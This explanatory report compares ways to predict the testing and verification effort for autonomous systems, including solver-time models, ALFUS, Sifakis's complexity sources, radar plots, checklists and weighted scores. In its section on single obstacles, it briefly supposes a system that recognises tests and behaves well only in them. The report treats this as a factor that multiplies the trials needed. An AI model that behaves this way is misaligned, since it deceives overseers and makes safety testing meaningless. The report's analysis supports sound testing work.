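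Predictions can also go out of date quickly, so a formula for solving time needs regular recalibration. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, the runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 cases within 116 seconds each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a claim by α,β-CROWN's developers that a new technique more than halved the running time for one type of problem. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new that year, and its two developers had built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant.

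### Learning to predict solving time

An empirical hardness model predicts how long a solver will take on a problem from several of the problem's features. To build one, researchers run the solver on many problems, record the times, and compute features of each problem that take little time to obtain. They then fit a formula or a machine-learning model that predicts the logarithm of the time, and check it on problems they held back.

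Researchers have long used these models on satisfiability problems such as the switch puzzles. One useful feature is the ratio of rules to switches. Large random puzzles with three switches per rule tend to be hardest at about 4.3 rules per switch. With far fewer rules, almost any setting works, and with far more, contradictions appear sooner. For 100 switches, a puzzle with 1,000 rules is therefore usually easier than one with 430, although it is more than twice as long.

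Other features describe how the rules overlap, or how far the solver gets in a short trial run. In *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2014), Hutter, Xu and colleagues used over a hundred features to predict how long the solver MiniSat would take on competition problems. Their best model was typically off by about a factor of three, so a problem predicted to take ten minutes might well take three minutes or half an hour. That is too imprecise for a timetable, but it can separate problems that take seconds from those that take hours.

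Ladner and colleagues' data could support a similar model for neural networks. Its features might include the number of undecided units, how loose the initial output bounds are, the input range and the training method. Researchers would have to account for unfinished runs, because leaving them out would make hard networks look easier than they are. In Kaulen's experiment, 2,994 of 60,000 runs timed out, so their solution times are known only to exceed 1,000 seconds. Researchers would also need a representative sample, since the competition deliberately includes many difficult cases.

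### Copying the method for test programmes

Empirical hardness models are poorly suited to whole test programmes. Researchers can time a verifier on thousands of problems, whereas Deonandan obtained complete data for one project. A verifier can also repeat a run exactly, but a test team's experience and staff change from one project to the next.

The method could work for small tasks that a team repeats often. A simulator that searches for collisions may run thousands of times, so engineers could learn how search time depends on the number of vehicles or the shape of the road. They could do the same for the time a person takes to set up a staged trial or review one argument in a safety case. For larger jobs, they could base their predictions on a short trial run, as the Good–Turing estimate does with early test logs.

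Test programmes have an equivalent of timeouts. When a programme stops because the money ran out, we know only that reaching the required confidence would have cost more than its budget.

### What the proof covers

A fast proof may cover only a narrow property. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 99 per cent of the cases for one group of networks that recognise objects in a room. The property allows the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, and a moving robot's camera shakes far more than that. Solving time also excludes the work of stating a property that matters, such as "recognises every pedestrian", which is difficult in itself.

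The proof may also not apply exactly to the robot's software. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result close to the limit can change from one machine to another. Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for incorrect results in the main part of the competition, and the winner received one.

Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to a formally verified system may invalidate the proof. Retraining the robot's network would therefore mean verifying it again, which could take much longer than the first time even with the same number of parameters.

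Proofs about components are also hard to combine into a claim about the whole machine. Leahy and colleagues explain that engineers often verify a model of the system and its surroundings, and can't include aspects of the surroundings they don't know about. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a spacecraft that uses a camera and a robotic arm to grasp debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including where the gripper should touch the object and how hard it should press. They combined formal proof with monitors that checked the system as it ran. Experiments on a physical test rig still revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

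## Whether one score is enough or a profile is needed

A machine can look easy to test by one measure and hard by another. A planner who has measured a delivery robot's connections, surroundings, failure modes and openings for attack can combine the results into one score or report them side by side as a profile.

### The case for one number

People who allocate money need a number, or at least a ranking. A director with 100 staff-years of testing to divide among six projects has to compare them in a common unit. A regulator who can examine only the hardest tenth of applications has to identify them. Profiles aren't enough for either decision if one robot has the larger attack surface and another works in busier streets.

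When measures are reported separately, anyone who uses them to decide which project gets more money still has to judge which measures matter more. Written weights let other people see and challenge that judgment. They also make it harder for a manager to stress whichever measure favours a preferred project.

### The case for several

Two projects with the same score may need different tests. For example, a robot that scores high because strangers can send it messages needs testing by security specialists, while one that scores high because it works outdoors needs testing through a winter.

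In the Department of Defense's guidebook, the methods that help depend partly on why a system is hard to test. The guidebook lists 15 methods that help with test coverage (sampling enough conditions) and 13 that help with integration (getting a system's parts to work together and with other systems). Eight methods are on both lists. Formal verification and automated searches for unusual results are only on the coverage list, while tests of how well people and machines work as a team are only on the integration list. A planner who knew only that a project was hard would have no reason to choose any method beyond the eight shared ones.

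How to combine measures also depends on which kind of difficulty the planner wants to predict. Total labour is the sum of the hours spent on each job, so if security tests take 2,000 hours, winter trials 3,000 and document reviews 1,000, the total is 6,000. When teams work in parallel, the longest job determines the calendar time. If the same jobs take four, eleven and three months, testing takes eleven months, and halving the security work doesn't shorten it.

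### ALFUS

An early profile is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which NIST and other US agencies developed in workshops from 2003 to 2007. It rates an unmanned system from 0 to 10 on each of three measures: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. If independence were the only measure, a washing machine would rate highly, because it completes a wash cycle without human help.

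Each axis score is a weighted average of more specific metrics. One metric for human independence is the share of mission time during which an operator intervenes. A proposed metric for the environment is the number of moves open to the robot divided by the number that are acceptable, meaning that they would serve its mission. In an empty field every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only 2 of 50 moves avoid a collision, the ratio is 25. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, although the tunnel is harder to travel through, so NIST proposes rating the difficulty of each acceptable move as well.

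In a worked example, a vehicle's move to a safe distance scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. NIST calculates

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

Dividing by the number of metrics instead of the sum of the weights makes the result too high. Dividing by the sum, 2.2, gives 7.1. With the same weights, the first method would give two scores of 10 an average of 11. The working group hadn't decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total, and recommended using only weights of 0 and 1 for the time being.

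NIST also considers averaging the three axes into a single index, but thinks this is probably an over-simplification. It gives three designs with the same total and asks whether that total means anything. The last column below is based on an added assumption that each extra point on an axis doubles the testing work for that axis.

| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total | Work if each point doubles it |
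|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 2⁵ + 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 96 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 2² + 2⁵ + 2⁸ = 292 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 2⁷ + 2² + 2⁶ = 196 |

On that assumption, one design needs three times as much work as another with the same total. Averages can also mislead within a single axis. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out a sophisticated mission, however good its tactics, so NIST suggests using the lower of the two scores in such cases.

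The axes also overlap. Rubble is part of the environment and also makes a search mission harder, so an analyst might count it on both axes. Some environments are hard only for certain machines, since a large vehicle crosses ditches more easily than a small one but has more trouble with narrow bridges.

roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page, objects that ALFUS has no standard way to divide a mission into tasks and no standard scoring scales, so competing companies could score the same robot differently. It describes two alternatives. Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential rates a machine before anyone gives it a mission, and keeps autonomy separate from success, so a robot that fails without help gets the same level as one that succeeds without help. Mission Performance Potential predicts the best a machine could do on a particular mission at a particular level of autonomy, and allows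 for performance to fall as autonomy rises.

None of these methods was designed to predict testing effort. ALFUS comes closest by suggesting that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the system has. A large gap probably also means more redesigns and repeated tests, but developers can only guess at the system's capability before they build it.

### Sifakis's sources of complexity

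Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, divides the difficulty of building an autonomous system into five parts.

| Source of complexity | What makes it worse |
|---|---|
| Perception | Ambiguous, noisy or very plentiful signals |
| Limited observability and control | Surroundings that the system can only partly sense or influence |
| Goal management | Goals that conflict, so the system must choose a compatible set |
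| Planning | Goals such as reaching a target or finding the best route, which are harder than avoiding a forbidden state |
| Adaptation | Uncertainty, including failures and attacks |

A chess-playing robot sees the whole board clearly, so it has to deal only with goal management and planning, while a self-driving car has to deal with all five. The chess robot's moves are easy to test, since a short program can check that each one is legal and count the wins. Complex planning can therefore make a system hard to build without making it hard to test.

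Sifakis doesn't assign numbers, but he says his model implies a partial order among agents with the same goals, so it can rank some pairs but not others. In the simplest order of this kind, one system ranks above another if it is at least as high on every line of the profile and higher on at least one. If each system is higher than the other on some line, neither ranks above the other. A partial order is less misleading than a total score, but it doesn't help a director who has to divide a budget.

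### Radar plots

Farrell and colleagues describe a 2024 workshop exercise in which a small group rated case studies from 0 to 5 on ten criteria. These included how open the environment is, how complex the perception is, how strict the regulation is, and how quickly a person would have to take over. The group also rated how much each system might need checking for six properties, such as security and fairness. It drew the results as radar plots, in which each criterion is a spoke and a line joins the ratings into a shape.

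The plots show where systems differ. Ratings for regulation ranged from 1 to 5, while every case study got 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change in the environment. Autonomous cars rated high on all six properties, and the plots for a factory robot and a fire-fighting drone covered much smaller areas.

Area is a poor summary, however, because it depends on the order of the spokes. With four spokes at right angles, the area is half the sum of the products of neighbouring ratings. Ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 give

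½ × (25 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 18

The same ratings in the order 5, 1, 5, 1 give an area of 10. The ten criteria also differ in what a high rating implies, since an open environment makes testing harder but a high degree of human control may make the system safer.

The group calls its ratings subjective and says that the numbers are discrete ratings, not a numerical scale. A 4 is therefore higher than a 2 but not twice as high, and there is no good reason to add ratings for different criteria. The group wanted to help engineers choose verification techniques. It proposes drawing a similar plot for each technique, showing which characteristics it handles well, and looking for one that matches the system's plot. Someone would first have to rate the techniques, which could be as subjective as rating the systems.

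### Checklists

A checklist is a profile in which every line is yes or no. Haugh and colleagues published ten challenges in 2018, taken from training materials that the US military was preparing. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook has thirteen specific challenges and two that apply to all autonomous systems. The table roughly matches the two lists.

| Subject | 2018 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
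| Seeing inside the machine | Instrumenting machine thinking | Black-box components |
| The machine's picture of the world | Comparing AI models to reality | |
| How behaviours combine | Linking performance to behaviours; emergent behaviour | Integration and interoperability |
| What the system should do | Tactics and training as design features | Requirements |
| Human partners | Human trust | Human-autonomy teaming |
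| Safety | Elevated safety concerns | Safety |
| Attack | Exploitable vulnerabilities | Exploitable vulnerabilities |
| Change after release | Post-fielding changes | Dynamic learning; mission evolution |
| Data | Checking training data | Data |
| Coverage | | Test adequacy and coverage |
| Ethics | | Ethics |
| The testing organisation | | Infrastructure; personnel |

The number of items a system ticks is a poor measure of how hard it is to test. Change after release is one item on the 2018 list and two on the 2025 list, so the same robot could get a higher count on the later list. Most autonomous systems would also tick most of the items. The 2025 list's items on staff and infrastructure depend on who does the testing, so they are useful for predicting calendar time but not for comparing designs.

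The 2025 list is more useful for choosing tests because the guidebook has a table that matches the challenges to 29 methods. The guidebook warns that no single method can produce enough evidence. The table doesn't show how much each method helps or costs, and it matches one entry, an end-to-end process that combines the other methods, to every challenge.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the US military draw up a checklist of characteristics that raise new concerns about assurance, and use it to identify projects that need extra resources and oversight early. This would bypass the argument over levels of autonomy, which the Defense Science Board also wanted to abandon. CNAS argues that a broad definition of autonomy would accidentally include old, well-understood software, and it doesn't want to rely on vendors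 to report themselves. It also wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts use AI, so that testers don't overlook any.

Officials could review any project that has at least one characteristic on a list. Two likely candidates for the list are features that CNAS considers distinctive of these systems: people can't explain why the system chose an action, and its behaviour is sensitive to its training data. An autopilot that holds a set altitude by fixed rules has neither feature, while a robot that learned to steer from video has both. The rule needs no weights, but it treats a project with one listed characteristic the same as a project with six.

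### Three systems compared

The illustrative scores below run from 0 to 5, and a higher score should mean harder testing. The warehouse robot carries shelves behind a fence that keeps people out. The robotaxi operates throughout a city. The software agent reads web pages, writes code and sends messages for a company.

| Measure | Warehouse robot | Robotaxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | 5 | 4 | 3 |
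| Size | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Connections inside the system | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Combinations of conditions | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Others that react to it | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Failure modes and how rare they must be | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Attack surface | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Difficulty of specifying behaviour | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Difficulty of setting up situations | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Difficulty of observing decisions | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Difficulty of judging results | 1 | 3 | 5 |
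| Change after testing | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Difficulty of formal proof | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **21** | **53** | **51** |

The warehouse robot has the highest level of autonomy because nobody supervises its trips, whereas the robotaxi can ask remote staff for advice and the agent needs approval for some actions. The agent scores only 2 for internal connections because a single neural network performs most of its functions. It also scores 2 for setting up situations because engineers can create a fake inbox in minutes, whereas they can't create a snowstorm to test the robotaxi.

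The agent would be hard to fit into existing frameworks. ALFUS covers only powered physical systems, and its list of environmental factors includes soil, vegetation and sea state. The Department of Defense's guidebook also covers only systems that act physically. A profile designed for vehicles could give the agent a low score simply because it runs entirely on a computer.

### How the weights change the ranking

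The next table applies different weights to the same scores.

| Weighting | Warehouse robot | Robotaxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures equal | 21 | 53 | 51 |
| Attack surface, specifying and judging count double | 24 | 62 | 66 |
| Failure modes and setting up situations count double | 24 | 62 | 56 |
| Level of autonomy only | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A security specialist might choose the second row and rank the agent as hardest, while a transport regulator might choose the third and rank the robotaxi as hardest. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, and nobody could tell from the scores which of them is right.

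The warehouse robot's ranking depends much less on the weights. It scores no higher than the other two on any measure except autonomy, and autonomy would have to count more than 33 times as much as each of the other measures before the warehouse robot ranked as harder than the robotaxi. If the scores are right, a planner can therefore be confident, without choosing exact weights, that the warehouse robot is the easiest of the three to test and verify.

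The two-point gap between the robotaxi and the agent is too small to trust, even with equal weights. If each rating has a standard error of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the difference between two totals of 13 ratings each has a standard error of 0.7 × √26, or about 3.6 points.

### When one obstacle decides the matter

Suppose a fourth system scores 1 on twelve measures and 5 on judging results, because nobody can tell whether its answers are right. Its total of 17 ranks it as easier to test than the warehouse robot, even though its developers can run as many trials as they like and learn almost nothing about how often it fails.

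The weighted sum hides this because it lets a good score on one measure make up for a bad score on another. Some difficulties multiply instead. If an oracle catches a share *c* of failures, and the system recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the number of failure-free trials needed is about

*n* ≈ 3 / [*p* · *c* · (1 − *r*)]

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the number of trials needed rises from 3,000 to 50,000 if the oracle catches 60 per cent of failures (*c* = 0.6) and the system recognises 90 per cent of tests as tests (*r* = 0.9). If *c* falls to 0 or *r* rises to 1, no number of trials is enough, whatever the system scores on other measures.

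One remedy is to investigate any system that has a 5 on any line, whatever its total. In the example, this rule would flag all three systems, including the warehouse robot because of its autonomy. A better rule would apply only to measures on which a bad enough score can make the whole test programme fail, such as the difficulty of judging results. The developers might then narrow the task until people can judge the results, instead of paying for more trials.

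### Testing whether raters agree

The workshop's radar plots contain one group's single set of ratings, so they can't show whether other people would give the same ratings. Testing this would require several engineers to rate the same written descriptions separately.

The raters will sometimes agree by chance, especially if most systems get similar ratings. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, allows for this:

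kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters give the same score to 30 of 50 systems, and chance alone would produce agreement on 15, kappa is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.43. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A weighted version gives partial credit for close scores, such as when one rater chooses 3 and the other 4.

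Clear definitions of each score should help raters agree. In ALFUS, for example, a system at level 7 for human independence needs an operator for 6 to 35 per cent of the mission, while one at level 4 needs an operator for 36 to 65 per cent. Two raters who timed the operator's involvement would usually agree on the level. Some raters should come from outside the developer, which may want a low score. But agreement shows only that raters can apply the scale consistently, not that its scores predict how hard a system is to test.

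### Testing whether the scores predict anything

To find out whether one score predicts as well as a profile, researchers could score projects before testing begins, then compare how well three formulas predict how much work testing and verification will take on projects not used to fit them. The first formula would use size alone, the second would use size and the total score, and the third would give every measure its own coefficient.

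A single score has the advantage of needing less data. By the rule of thumb of five finished projects per variable, a formula with size and a total needs about 10 projects, while one with all 13 measures needs about 65. Until that many projects are finished, weights fitted to a full profile would mostly reflect chance. A shorter profile would need fewer projects. Leahy and colleagues, for instance, trace the difficulty of verification to two related challenges, uncertainty and context, but nobody has shown that two are enough.

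Researchers would need less data to test a profile's main advantage, which is its ability to indicate which tests a project needs. Suppose they divide test work into five kinds and use each project's profile to predict which kind will take longest. Random guesses would be right for about 4 of 20 projects, and for 9 or more only about 1 per cent of the time. But if live trials take longest in most projects, a planner who always names live trials will also do well, so the profile has to beat that planner as well as random guessing.
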